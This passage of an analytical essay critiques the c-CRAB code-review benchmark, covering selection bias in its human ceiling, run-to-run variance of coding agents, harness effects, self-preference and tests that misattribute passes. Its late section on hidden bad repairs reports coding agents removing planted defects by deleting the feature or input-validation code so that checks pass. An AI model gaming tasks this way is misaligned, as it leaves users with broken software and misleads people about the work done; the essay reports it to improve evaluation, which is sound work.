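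Claude Code has a clear lead, passing 28 more tests than Codex. The order of Devin Review, PR-Agent and Codex is less certain because their scores are all within 5 percentage points of one another, and each score has a standard error of about 3 points, assuming the 234 tests are independent. Claude Code is also the fixing agent, and Zhang and colleagues do not examine whether it follows its own comments more readily than those of other tools.

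Almost all of the differences come from the structural tests. On the behavioural tests, three of the four tools passed the same number.

Writing more comments may have helped, since each one is another chance to raise the issue that the test covers. Codex wrote the fewest comments and had the lowest score, but it passed one test for about every 7 comments, compared with one for every 18 from Claude Code. The number of comments cannot be the whole explanation, because Devin Review wrote slightly more than Claude Code but passed 17 fewer tests.

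Together, the four tools passed 97 of the 234 tests, or 41.5%. The paper's introduction uses this combined figure when it says that current systems identify "only about 40%" of the issues; no single tool came close to it. The tools' results overlapped a good deal. On average, 2.4 of the four tools passed each of the 97 tests, and the other three together added only 22 to Claude Code's 75. For the remaining 137 tests, none of the four reviews led to a passing repair, although a human comment had done so with the same agent.

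### Useful comments that do not raise the score

A low score could mean that a tool's comments are poor, or that they are good but concern other problems. To find out, Zhang and colleagues had two annotators evaluate all 92 comments that the four tools wrote on six randomly chosen pull requests. The annotators had access to the full projects, judged each comment independently, and then discussed their disagreements. They counted a comment as useful if it pointed out a valid issue or suggested an improvement to the code. They found 77 of the 92 comments (84%) useful, and the rates for individual tools ranged from 78% to 94%.

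The 84% is consistent with the low pass rates because it is a share of the comments that the tools wrote, while the pass rate is a share of the issues that human reviewers raised. If a human reviewer raised one issue and a tool wrote seven valid comments that all missed it, the tool's review would be 100% useful but score zero.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that pass rates are low because tools and human reviewers focus on different concerns, not because the tools' reviews are poor. The check provides only modest support for the claim about review quality. It covers comments from only six pull requests, less than 3% of the tools' 3,528 comments, and its definition of "useful" includes minor suggestions. Different concerns probably explain many of the failures, but not all. In the PostHog case, Claude Code raised the same concern as the human reviewer but failed the test because it recommended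 a different fix.

A comparison of topics gives better evidence that the tools and human reviewers have different concerns. Two of the researchers sorted the comments by hand into ten categories, such as security, documentation and efficiency. The tools commented more often than human reviewers on robustness (mainly the handling of unusual inputs) and testing, and much less often on design, documentation and maintainability.

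Pass rates were relatively high for tests based on human comments about robustness and functional correctness, and low for documentation and design. For maintainability, they ranged from 7.9% to 27.0% depending on the tool. Zhang and colleagues suggest that robustness and correctness problems are often visible in the patch itself, while problems in the other categories depend on conventions that a project has developed over time and may never have written down.

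In one example, from the machine-learning library PyTorch Lightning, a reviewer asked the author to replace `IS_COLAB` with `os.getenv('COLAB_GPU')` for consistency with the existing code. A maintainer would know this convention, but a review tool would be unlikely to infer it from the patch alone. The agents in Wynter's experiment likewise often missed breaches of a project's architectural rules when they worked without findings.

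## Whether the check holds for another run or another agent

The fixing agent passed every test that remains in c-CRAB at least once when given the reference comment, so Zhang and colleagues call the remaining instances "solvable". But a later failure can be blamed on the review tool only if the agent would succeed every time it received an equally good comment, and one success doesn't show that. Coding agents often pass a task in one run and fail it in the next, and a different agent may fail it every time.

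### Why human reviewers score 100%

In c-CRAB's results, human reviewers pass all 234 tests and the best review tool passes 75. Zhang and colleagues chose the tests by running the agent with the human comments and keeping only the tests it passed. They then scored the review tools on this fixed set. Selecting tests this way always gives the human comments a score of 100%, even if the agent passed by luck.

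Suppose an agent passed each test with probability one half, whatever the comment said. The check would keep about 240 of the 481 tests, and the human comments would score 100% on those tests. In a second run with the same comments, the score would be about 50%.

Zhang and colleagues do not describe a second run. Its expected result is the benchmark's ceiling, the score a review tool would get if its comments were as good as the reference comments. (A tool that wrote clearer comments than the human reviewers could do better still.)

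The ceiling depends on how reliably the agent resolves each item (a comment and its test). Let p be the probability that the agent passes the test in one attempt when given the reference comment. Suppose that half of 1,000 items are easy, with p = 0.9, and half are hard, with p = 0.3. A check with one attempt keeps about 450 easy items and 150 hard ones. In a new run, the agent passes about 405 of those easy items and 45 of the hard ones, for a total of 450 out of 600, so the ceiling is about 75%.

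Now suppose the check allows three attempts and requires only one success. If the attempts are independent, an item passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)³, which is 99.9% for an easy item and 65.7% for a hard one. The benchmark keeps 828 items, but the ceiling falls to 66%.

| Rule for keeping an item | Easy items kept | Hard items kept | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 500 | 500 | 60% |
| One attempt, which must pass | 450 | 150 | 75% |
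| Three attempts, at least one must pass | 500 | 328 | 66% |
| Three attempts, all must pass | 364 | 14 | 88% |

In general, if r(p) is the probability that the rule keeps an item the agent solves with probability p, the ceiling is E[p·r(p)] / E[r(p)], where E is the average over all items before the check. Allowing extra attempts keeps more hard items, which the agent will often fail later. Requiring three passes raises the ceiling to 88% but removes nearly all the hard items.

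c-CRAB used the lenient kind of rule, with an unspecified number of attempts. Its survival rate of 49% sets only loose limits on the ceiling. If the agent had one attempt, the ceiling is at least 49%, the value it would have if every item were equally hard. With three attempts, the lower limit is 20%. The ceiling reaches 100% only if the agent always gets the same result on the same item. Measurements of real agents help to narrow this range.

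### How much coding agents vary between runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran six agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times at each of two settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation remained even at temperature zero, where the model should always choose the most probable continuation. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests can still change the output.

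Small differences between runs can quickly lead to different results. In one task, the agent had to add a method for looping over the pages of a `Paginator` object in the web framework Django. Two runs of the same agent at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then one run searched a single file, and the other searched the whole directory. The first run inserted the method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax, while the second solved the task.

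Total scores hide much of this variation, because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. One of the agents, DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold, solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run. Bjarnason and colleagues estimated that it would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so its result would vary between attempts on 37.4% of the tasks. The stronger Devstral-2 solved 63.5% in an average run, 76.2% at least once in five attempts and 49.1% in all five.

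By these figures, a benchmark that kept every task the agent solved at least once in five attempts would have a ceiling of at most 65% (34.4/52.9) for DeepSWE-preview and 83% for Devstral-2.

Newer and stronger agents are steadier, but their results still vary noticeably between identical runs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, reran agents built on recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, without changing anything. The median pair of identical runs gave different results on 13% of the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that human annotators expected to take more than an hour. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code passed 36, 37 and 36 of these tasks in three runs. On 445 easier tasks, two runs with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash differed on 6 to 8%.

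Other benchmarks show more variation. *AgentLens* (2026) ran GLM-5.1, a mid-range model chosen because it was likely to be erratic, five times on each of 32 test cases. The model passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests coding work beyond fixing issues, agents succeeded in all three trials on only a third to a half of the tasks they solved at least once.

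*EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of 32 evolving web applications, ran c-CRAB's fixing model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, three times in a different scaffold from c-CRAB's. The model's grade had a standard deviation of about 0.025, compared with 0.004 for the newer Claude Fable 5. Three runs give only a coarse estimate, but Sonnet 4.6 was among the most variable of the models rerun.

### A rough estimate of c-CRAB's ceiling

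Two identical runs are enough to estimate the ceiling after a check with one attempt. When the runs disagree on an item, it is equally likely that the first run passed and the second failed, or the reverse. If f is the share of items on which they disagree and m is the average pass rate, then f/2 of all items pass first and fail later. The ceiling is therefore:

1 − f / (2m)

On Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks, f was typically 0.13 and the agents passed about half the tasks, so the formula gives 87%. On their 445 easier tasks, it gives about 96% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The 87% figure is probably the better guide to c-CRAB, where the agent passed 49% of the tests. The true ceiling could well be lower, because a vague review comment leaves more to chance than a detailed issue, and c-CRAB's agent may have had several attempts at each item. In the example with p = 0.9 and p = 0.3, two runs would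 disagree on 30% of the items, so that agent's results vary much more between runs than those of most agents Liu and Han tested.

If the ceiling were 87%, Claude Code's score of 32.1% would be 37% of what the human comments could achieve, which is still a large gap between the review tools and human reviewers. The 100% in the results would exaggerate that gap, but there would still be a gap unless the ceiling were far below 87%.

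Random variation also affects the comparison between review tools. If reruns changed 13% of the results on 234 tests, the fixing agent alone would give each tool's score a standard deviation of about four tests, or 1.7 percentage points. Devin Review's lead over PR-Agent was also four tests. The review tools are language models and would write somewhat different comments in another run, adding more variation.

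Repeated runs are already standard on some leaderboards, such as Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line tasks and requires at least five trials per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026). One new run with c-CRAB's 234 reference comments would replace the human score of 100% with a measured ceiling. If the result were close to 87%, its standard error would be about 2 points.

### Whether another agent would pass the same items

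Using the same agent for validation and evaluation excludes most items that are too hard for it, but validating with a different agent would have kept a different set. That other agent might also fail on some items that Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed.

*Feedback Friction* gives some idea of how much the sets might differ between models. Jiang and colleagues had models try to correct their answers using feedback based on the true solution, then compared the questions that three Llama models still got wrong. Of the 14 AIME mathematics problems that at least one model failed, all three failed 5 (36%). The overlap was 2 of 29 (7%) on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 1 of 141 on five-digit multiplication.

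These percentages probably make the models look more different than they are. The three models can't share more failures than the strongest model has, and it sometimes failed very few questions. On multiplication, for example, the two weaker models shared 21 failures, while the strongest shared three failures with one of them and one failure with the other. But all three models come from the same company, so the failures of agents from different companies might overlap even less.

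Agents tend to struggle with similar kinds of work. In *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026) ran six agents on 2,487 programming tasks. Three used Claude models, including Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, and three used Qwen models. For all six, the tasks an agent solved tended to need less widely spread changes, in code with fewer connections to the rest of the project. The associations were weak to moderate, so two agents could share this tendency and still differ on many individual tasks. Agents would probably agree on the easiest and hardest comments in c-CRAB and differ on many in between.

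The choice of agent could also affect the ranking of the review tools. Using the same fixing agent for every tool preserves the expected ranking if the agent uses all the tools' reviews equally well, but it may not. An agent that can work through a long list would favor Claude Code, whose reviews are long, while one that often misses items after the first few would favor Codex, whose reviews are short. Zhang and colleagues used only one fixing agent, so their results cannot show whether the ranking would hold with another.

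### Whether the scaffold matters as much as the model

Changing the agent can mean changing its model, its scaffold (which many recent papers call a harness), or both. The largest comparison, *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), combined seven harnesses with ten models on 274 general work tasks. For nine of the models, scores with the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points on a scale of 100. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 with OpenCode and 25.9 with Goose.

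Part of the problem with Goose was that Qwen tried to use tools Goose didn't provide. In the runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, this happened 69 times, almost always when Qwen was trying to read a file. Goose is designed for models to read text files through the command line. Other models managed this, but Qwen often failed to finish the task even after finding another way to read the files.

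The smaller gaps may be due to chance, because Yao and colleagues ran each combination of task, model and harness only once. The best and worst of seven single runs will differ considerably even if the harnesses are equally good. Liu and Han addressed this problem by comparing each change of harness with a plain rerun. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent, and no harness was consistently best. On the 45 hard tasks, switching harness changed 13% of the results, the same as rerunning the same harness, while switching model changed 26%.

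One of their comparisons shows how easily chance can look like a harness effect. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 easier tasks, the first run put the three harnesses almost level, with at most 0.2 points between the best and the worst. When Liu and Han repeated the run, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, a statistically significant difference. With both runs combined, none of the differences was significant.

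Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. They paired three agents with two models and ran each pairing 52 times on the same task, a program that predicts flight delays. Identical runs typically varied by more than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. Comparisons based on three runs of each pairing put the weaker one ahead 28 to 44% of the time. A benchmark's designers could therefore easily choose the wrong fixing agent after a short trial.

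Some harness effects are real. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses on the 445 tasks. Liu and Han traced the gap to responses that reached the length limit. Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 runs that ended this way failed. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points.

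The evidence is mixed on whether Claude models do better with Claude Code than with other scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. Liu and Han found no such advantage for the newer Opus 5.5 on their hard tasks, and an advantage of only about 2 points on their easier tasks. Their evidence is better for current models because they had reruns to compare with.

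A new scaffold would therefore usually change the validation result on about as many items as another run with the old one. A new model would probably change more, and those changes would be more likely to persist across runs. Liu and Han compared two Qwen models in two runs. Of the 15 tasks on which the models disagreed both times, the same model won both times on 10. When they compared harnesses in the same way, the same harness won both times on 5 of 12 tasks, about what chance would produce. The counts are small, but they suggest that models have their own strengths on particular tasks and that harnesses mostly do not.

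### What a stronger fixing agent would change

A stronger agent would resolve some of the 247 items that Zhang and colleagues discarded and fail less often on the 234 they kept. Both effects are useful, because the benchmark would cover more comments and have a higher ceiling. But a stronger agent also fixes more faults that nobody pointed out, so a poor review is more likely to lead to a passing test.

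In Wynter's experiment with planted defects, the stronger Claude Fable 5.1 repaired more pull requests than Claude Haiku 4.5, both with a checker's findings and without them. The findings added 43 percentage points for Haiku and 48 for Fable, so testing with Fable would separate good review tools from poor ones only slightly better than testing with Haiku, even though Fable is much better at making repairs.

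Feedback that helps a weaker agent may not help a stronger one. In *WatchPoint*, Yang, Yang and Liu (2026) gave coding agents two attempts at each task in a set of web projects. After a failed first attempt, the agent received the test errors and, in some runs, a diagnosis from another model that had inspected the running application. With the weaker MiniMax M2.7, the diagnoses raised the share of tasks solved from 26.6% to about 28%. The stronger GLM-5 solved 44.5% with test errors alone and 37.7% when it also received diagnoses. Chance probably explains some of that drop, because GLM-5 also solved fewer tasks at the first attempt in the runs with diagnoses. Failing a task twice also ended the project, so bad luck on one task could affect many results.

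c-CRAB's fixing agent never sees the test errors, so it depends more on the review than GLM-5 did. Faults that are visible in the code are a different matter. A strong agent may notice them while it is editing, and then every review tool gets credit for them. Only a no-feedback control, in which the agent gets an empty or uninformative review, would show how often this happens.

### When to repeat the check

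A change of model clearly calls for a new check, but a change in only the scaffold's version may not. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a release of Claude Code a year older than the current one, and its score on the 45 hard tasks was within one task of its scores with the current release. They also cite a study that found no significant gain in score across 35 consecutive releases of another harness. Running a small sample of reference comments several times on the old and new versions should be enough to detect a serious problem such as OpenCode's handling of long responses.

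Changing the settings can affect results more than changing versions. When Liu and Han stopped Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from reasoning before it answered, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent and rose by 2 to 3 points in the other two harnesses. A lower spending limit can also make an agent fail tasks it could otherwise solve, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the Java tasks in OmniCode. Anyone who changes the reasoning setting, the tools, the prompt or the budget should therefore repeat the check.

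The company hosting a model may also change the version or the servers behind its name at any time without notice, and users cannot prevent this (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka). Repeating some of the reference comments alongside each evaluation would at least reveal a large change.

A new agent should start with all 481 comments that have tests, because checking only the 234 survivors would leave out the comments that the old agent could not resolve. Liu and Han paid about $0.40 per attempt for Claude Opus 5.5 on their hard tasks. At that price, one attempt at each of the 481 comments would cost about $190, which should be manageable. Scores from before and after the change of agent would not be comparable, so the review tools would also need new evaluations.

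### Claude Code as both fixing agent and review tool

Claude Code, the fixing agent in c-CRAB, was also the highest-scoring review tool. Zhang and colleagues do not name the model Claude Code used to write its reviews, but it was presumably Sonnet 4.6 or another Claude model.

This overlap could favour Claude Code. The fixing agent may find comments from a similar model easier to follow, and may be more likely to accept a suggestion it would have made itself. The selection of items may also help, since the check kept only the human comments that Claude Code could act on. If a model is better at noticing the kinds of problem it can fix, the benchmark would contain more of the problems that Claude Code is good at finding.

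The overlap could also put Claude Code at a disadvantage. If the reviewer and the fixing agent notice the same faults, the fixing agent may repair them even when the review it receives doesn't mention them. Other tools would then get credit for repairs of faults that only Claude Code had reported.

c-CRAB's results fit a bias in Claude Code's favour, but they have other explanations. Claude Code's lead comes mostly from the structural tests, which often demand one particular change, so an agent that followed Claude Code's suggestions more closely could produce this pattern. Claude Code may also simply have recommended the right change more often.

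A bias would have to be large to account for the whole lead. Suppose Claude Code's and Devin Review's reviews contained the needed information equally often, and no repair passed without it. The fixing agent would have to succeed about 29% more often with Claude Code's reviews, for example 90% of the time instead of 70%, to produce 75 passes with Claude Code's reviews and 58 with Devin Review's. A smaller bias combined with chance could still account for much of the difference.

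Evidence from other experiments is indirect. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang and colleagues compared feedback that three Llama models had written for themselves with feedback from GPT-4.1 mini, a model from another company. Both kinds of feedback drew on the correct answer, and the Llama models improved more with GPT-4.1 mini's. In an experiment by Olausson and colleagues, GPT-4 likewise repaired more of its own programs with human explanations than with its own. In both cases the outside feedback was probably better, which could have hidden a preference for familiar feedback. A direct test would keep the content of the comments the same and vary only which model had written them.

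The simplest test for c-CRAB would be to repeat the evaluation with another company's fixing agent and see whether Claude Code keeps its lead. That agent would need its own validation check on all 481 comments. Otherwise it would be working on items that Claude Code had selected, and any advantage Claude Code gained from the selection would remain.

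## Failures and passes that the check still misattributes

Even if the fixing agent gave the same result on every run, some of c-CRAB's results would still mislead. A validation pass shows that one comment led the agent to a repair that the test accepts. Another good comment might lead to a different repair that the same test rejects. The check also doesn't show whether the agent would have passed with a useless comment or none.

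### A correct warning that failed the test

In the PostHog case, the field under review holds a list of column names and has a limit of 200 characters. The human reviewer asked for a `TextField` because someone might enter "three 60-character-long columns here, and boom, we're out of space". Claude Code also warned that the limit "may silently truncate very long property names or cause save failures". But it suggested a limit of 400, the same as a similar field in the project, and the resulting repair failed the test, which checks for a `TextField`.

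Claude Code's warning describes real behaviour of Django, the web framework that PostHog uses. In the bug report *ArrayField with nested CharField with a max_length silently truncates overlong values*, de Stigter (2024) describes saving a 100-character string in the same kind of field with a limit of 63. Django stored the first 63 characters and raised no error. Another contributor reproduced this on versions 4.2 and 5.0 and on the development version, though PostHog may have been using a different version.

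The example in the bug report also shows that the limit applies to each string in the list, so three 60-character names would fit easily. The human reviewer seems to have thought the names shared the 200 characters, but even then they would total only 180. Claude Code's comment describes the fault more accurately than the reviewer's.

The human reviewer proposed the better fix, however, because a `TextField` has no length limit, while a limit of 400 only changes where Django cuts a name short. The documentation for PostgreSQL, the database behind this kind of field, also advises against "making up an arbitrary length limit". Zhang and colleagues call Claude Code's suggestion "a trivial mitigation" and argue that agreeing with a reviewer's intent includes proposing a fix of similar quality. They say the failed test shows that c-CRAB captures this intent more precisely than a language model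 judge does.

Claude Code found the fault but got the same score as a tool that wrote nothing. Zhang and colleagues say that it "does a good job at defect detection" in this case, yet they describe the pass rate as the extent to which tools identify the issues that humans found. The result is wrong as a measure of whether the tool identified the issue, though it makes sense as a measure of whether a review leads to the human reviewer's fix.

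The test could also reject a complete fix. According to the PostgreSQL documentation, a `character varying` column without a stated length also stores long strings with no specific upper limit, and it performs the same as a `text` column. A repair that used such a column would solve the problem without containing the word `TextField`.

Whether a test is too strict depends on what the repair was supposed to achieve. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, allows a repair to differ from the reference solution if it meets the task's specification. In c-CRAB, the only specification is the human comment. If the repair has to follow the comment's wording, it must use `TextField`, but if it only has to fix the underlying problem, a high enough limit might work.

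The validation check could not have caught this, because the human comment contains the word that the test checks for. If the reviewer had written only that 200 characters might be too few, the fixing agent might have raised the limit and failed the test, which would have removed the item from the benchmark. The check tends to remove tests that require a detail missing from the human comment, but it keeps tests when the comment states the required detail. A review tool that describes the same fault differently has to lead the agent to that detail, even though the tool was not given it.

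### Tests that inspect the source code

The PostHog test is one of c-CRAB's 192 structural tests (82.1% of the total), which inspect the code without running it. The other 42 tests are behavioural and do run the code. A behavioural test usually lets the agent choose how to write the repair. The Telegram test, for example, accepts any revision in which the function returns False for `[1]`. A structural test allows fewer alternatives because it checks how the code is written. It can also accept code that does not work if the code contains the expected pattern.

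But many review comments ask for changes that don't affect the program's behaviour, such as a clearer function name or a correction to the documentation, so behavioural tests can't check them. Excluding structural tests would therefore leave a small benchmark, mostly about bugs, that omits much of what human reviewers write about.

Across the four review tools combined, the agent passed 36% of the behavioural tests and 23% of the structural ones. Tests that reject good alternatives could produce this gap. The subject matter could too, because the structural tests probably include most of the comments about documentation and project conventions, which the tools often missed.

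### Whether the tests match the comments

Zhang and colleagues checked test quality on a random sample of 50 instances. Two of them independently read each test, the human comment and the relevant part of the diff, and judged whether the test faithfully captured the reviewer's concern. The two agreed 84% of the time, which the team takes as a sign that the tests generally match the comments well. The team attributes the remaining cases to tests that covered only part of a comment and to occasional "overfitting of tests to specific implementations".

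The 84% measures how often the annotators agreed with each other, not how often the tests were right. It includes any cases where both annotators rejected a test, and the paper does not report how many there were. Annotators could also reach this rate without reading the tests carefully. If each approved 91% of the tests at random, they would agree on about 84% of them, because 0.91² + 0.09² ≈ 0.84. A kappa score would correct for chance agreement, but the paper does not give one.

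At best, the annotators both approved every test they agreed on. At least one of them would still have had doubts about the tests in the other 16% of the sample. If the same share holds for all 234 tests, that is roughly 37 tests. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 84% agreement rate runs from about 71% to 92%.

The question the annotators answered also doesn't establish whether a test is too strict, because a test can capture a comment faithfully and still reject other correct repairs. Annotators would probably approve the PostHog test, since the reviewer asked for a `TextField` and the test looks for one. To find out whether a test is too strict, someone has to write a different correct repair and run the test on it. Audits of other benchmarks have found such tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026), for example, found that 53 of its 500 strengthened test sets depended on details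 of the reference solution.

Reading a test can also miss faults that appear when it runs. The replication *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* found that the published tests for MBPP, the Python exercises behind MBPP+, contained checks that looked reasonable but never ran, because they were inside a function that nothing called. The same study audited the labels of its programs by running stronger tests, but later found inputs that exposed defects in 79 programs that had passed.

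*Decided or Open?* (2026) measures false rejections without relying on anyone's judgment. Language models often reproduce a developer's fix exactly, apart from spacing and comments. If the testing setup works, these copies must pass, so the share that fail shows how often the setup rejects correct fixes. Applied to c-CRAB, the method would detect crashes and unstable tests but not strict ones, because every c-CRAB test already accepts the project's own fix.

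### Passes that owe nothing to the review

If a test fails on the original pull request and passes after the revision, Zhang and colleagues "attribute the improvement to the usefulness of the review feedback". But the agent might have noticed the fault while editing the file for another reason, or it might have rewritten the faulty lines in response to a comment about something else.

The earlier model, in which *a* and *b* are the chances of a pass with and without the needed information, shows how much this matters. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a passing repair came from a review with that information is:

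P(good feedback | pass) = qa / [qa + (1 − q)b]

With *q* = 0.4, *a* = 0.93 and *b* = 0.05, the probability that a pass followed a review containing what the agent needed is 93%. If *b* rises to 0.45, Wynter's figure for Claude Fable 5.1 working alone, the probability falls to 58%, so 42% of passes would follow reviews that lacked it.

A longer review gives the agent more reasons to edit the code. Claude Code wrote an average of 7.3 comments per pull request, and Codex wrote 1.8. If each irrelevant comment had a 2% chance of leading to a passing repair by accident, a review of Claude Code's average length would produce an accidental pass about 14% of the time, compared with 4% for Codex. The 2% is invented, but a small effect per comment could account for much of the 12-point difference between their scores. However, Devin Review scored lower than Claude Code with equally long reviews.

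A benchmark that counts only verdicts also gives full credit to reviewers who reject a wrong patch for the wrong reason. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), three Claude models at three levels of reasoning effort reviewed 55 patches that looked plausible but were wrong. They rejected these patches 205 times in total. According to language models that classified the reviews, 146 of those rejections named the defect that the tests checked, 23 named it in part and 36 named something else.

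### What a no-feedback control would show

Zhang and colleagues report no run in which the fixing agent received an empty or uninformative review. Such a run would estimate *b* for c-CRAB, and a rerun of the human comments would estimate *a*. If s is a tool's pass rate, the share of its reviews with the needed information would then be roughly:

q = (s − b) / (a − b)

The table applies this formula to two of the tools, taking a = 0.87 from the earlier rough estimate of the ceiling. The values of *b* are hypothetical.

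| Tests passed without feedback (b) | Estimated q for Claude Code | Estimated q for Codex |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 23% |
| 10% | 29% | 13% |
| 20% | 18% | 0% |

If the agent passed 20% of the tests unaided, Codex's reviews would have contributed almost nothing. At 10%, Claude Code's reviews would be more than twice as informative as Codex's, although Claude Code's published score is only 1.6 times as high. Unless Codex's reviews made the repairs worse, *b* is unlikely to be much above 20%, because Codex's score is 20.1%. The unaided passes are probably concentrated among the 97 tests that the agent passed with at least one tool's review. The agent failed the other 137 in all four evaluations, so it rarely repairs those faults by itself.

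Wynter compared how often the same coding agent repaired the planted defects alone and with comments from GitHub Copilot's code review. Claude Sonnet 5.5 repaired them in 47% of runs alone and 46% with the comments. Without the control, the 46% might have been credited to the reviewer. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 28% alone to 40% with the comments, but the difference was not statistically significant. These figures count repairs whether or not the code compiles. Copilot had no special instructions about the projects' rules, which most of the defects broke, so it might do better with such instructions.

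A smaller comparison in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) gave a similar result. Claude wrote patches for 44 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, then revised them after either an ordinary review or one with additional guidance. The original patches resolved 33 tasks, compared with 32 after the ordinary review and 33 after the guided review. Without the original count, both kinds of review would have appeared to work about three quarters of the time.

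The control's instructions need careful wording. On five pull requests without any defects, Wynter's agents edited the code or deleted the feature in 66 of 75 runs when asked to review the changes and fix any problems. When asked to fix the findings of a checker that had found nothing, they left the code alone in all 75 runs. An empty review could therefore make *b* look too low, because the agent may just stop, while an instruction to look for problems could make it look too high. The safest control would keep c-CRAB's normal prompt, budget and tools, and supply a review of ordinary length that does not mention the tested issue.

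Using more than one uninformative review would also help. *Critique-GRPO* (2025), a study of training models with written criticism, tested a model on questions it had answered wrongly in all four attempts, so that lucky corrections would be rare. When the model was told only that its answer was wrong, 3.6% of its new answers were correct, compared with 44.7% when it received a critique that worked through the reasoning. A similar comparison in code review could separate the effect of knowing that a fault exists from the effect of an explanation.

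Even with a good control, subtracting *b* does not give the exact effect of a review, because feedback can also stop an agent from finding problems on its own. In one of Wynter's pull requests, a change to a function broke four calls to it, but the checker reported only one. Haiku repaired the defect in all five runs without the checker, but in four of the five runs with it, Haiku fixed only the reported call.

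### Keeping only items that need the feedback

The control can also help to choose the items. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillLearnBench*, tested methods for writing skills, which are documents that tell an agent how to carry out a kind of task. They wanted tasks that an agent could solve with a good skill but not reliably without one, so each of their 100 task instances had to meet two conditions:

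- The agent attempted the instance ten times without a skill and passed no more than half the time.
- The same model or a stronger one succeeded at least once with a skill written by a human.

c-CRAB's validation check corresponds to the second condition, but c-CRAB has nothing like the first. The first is fairly lenient, since an agent can pass an instance five times out of ten and still need no help on half its attempts. In practice, the two conditions together produced a large difference. In the main evaluation, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model behind c-CRAB's fixing agent, scored 10.2% without skills and 74.5% with the human-written ones.

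Zhong and colleagues therefore have measured scores for both the human reference and no help. Selecting instances with the human skills does not automatically give those skills a score of 100%. This makes the scores of automatically written skills easier to interpret. The best method covered about 45% of the distance between the two reference scores, calculated with the formula for q above, with the human skills setting the value of *a*.

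c-CRAB could apply the first condition at little cost. Ten runs without feedback on each of the 184 pull requests would make 1,840 runs, or about $740 at the $0.40 per attempt that Liu and Han paid for Claude Opus 5.5. The harder question is which items to give up. The agent would most often repair faults that are visible in the code, so the benchmark would lose tests about crashes and incorrect results and keep more about project conventions. A stronger fixing agent would also repair more faults unaided, leaving fewer items with each new model.

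### Passes that hide a bad repair

A passing test shows only that the code meets the test's conditions. In the Telegram case, a revision that made the function always return False would pass, although the library would then reject every valid keyboard. Codex also warned about `[]` and `[[]]`, but the test does not cover them, so a repair could ignore both and pass. Other benchmarks have similar gaps. For example, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) removed a task whose tests accepted a cache that never stored anything.

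Coding agents sometimes take such shortcuts. Many of the planted defects in Wynter's *Fixed or Deleted?* were in files that the pull request had just added, so an agent could remove a defect by deleting the file, which also removed the feature. The scoring program counted these deletions separately from repairs. It first checked whether the defects were gone, then whether every new non-test file still existed and contained code. When the feature was a rename, it also counted undoing the rename as removing the feature.

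Wynter ran each model alone, with the checker's findings, and with the findings but the deletion check turned off. The deletion check alerts an agent when it has removed a new file. The table gives the number of runs, out of 125, in which both the defects and the feature were gone.

| Model | Working alone | With findings, deletion check off | With findings, deletion check on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
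| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

Without the deletion check, Sonnet removed the feature about as often with accurate findings as without them, and Haiku removed it more often with them. With the check on, most of these removals became repairs. Sonnet made a repair that compiled and kept the feature in 90% of runs, up from 70% without the check. Fable's rate rose from 85% to 93%, which could be due to chance.

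Counting deletions as repairs would also have changed the ranking of the models. Working alone, Fable got rid of the defects in 80% of runs and Sonnet in 72%. Once the deletions are excluded, Fable's rate falls to 45% and Sonnet's to 47%.

The deletion check missed 21 runs on Python projects in which the agent kept the file but removed the code that validated the user's input, because that code contained the forbidden import. Wynter found these cases by inspecting the changes after the automatic scoring.

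c-CRAB's tests offer some protection against deletion. A behavioural test will usually fail if the function it calls no longer exists, and a structural test that requires `TextField` will normally fail if the field is gone. A structural test that only requires some unwanted code to be absent would pass. The paper does not say how many tests are of this kind. Nor would the validation check find them: if the agent responded to the human comment by deleting the feature and the test passed, the item would stay in the benchmark.

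*SWE-Gate* (2026) addresses this problem when building its items. Each item has a functional test for the bug and a separate test for a requirement that a reviewer might impose. It also has two reference repairs, one that passes both tests and one that fixes the bug but breaks the requirement. The second test has to reject the latter. c-CRAB's fail-then-pass rule runs each test only on the unrepaired code and one good repair. Adding a deliberately bad repair, such as a keyboard function that always returns False, would expose some tests that are too easy to pass.

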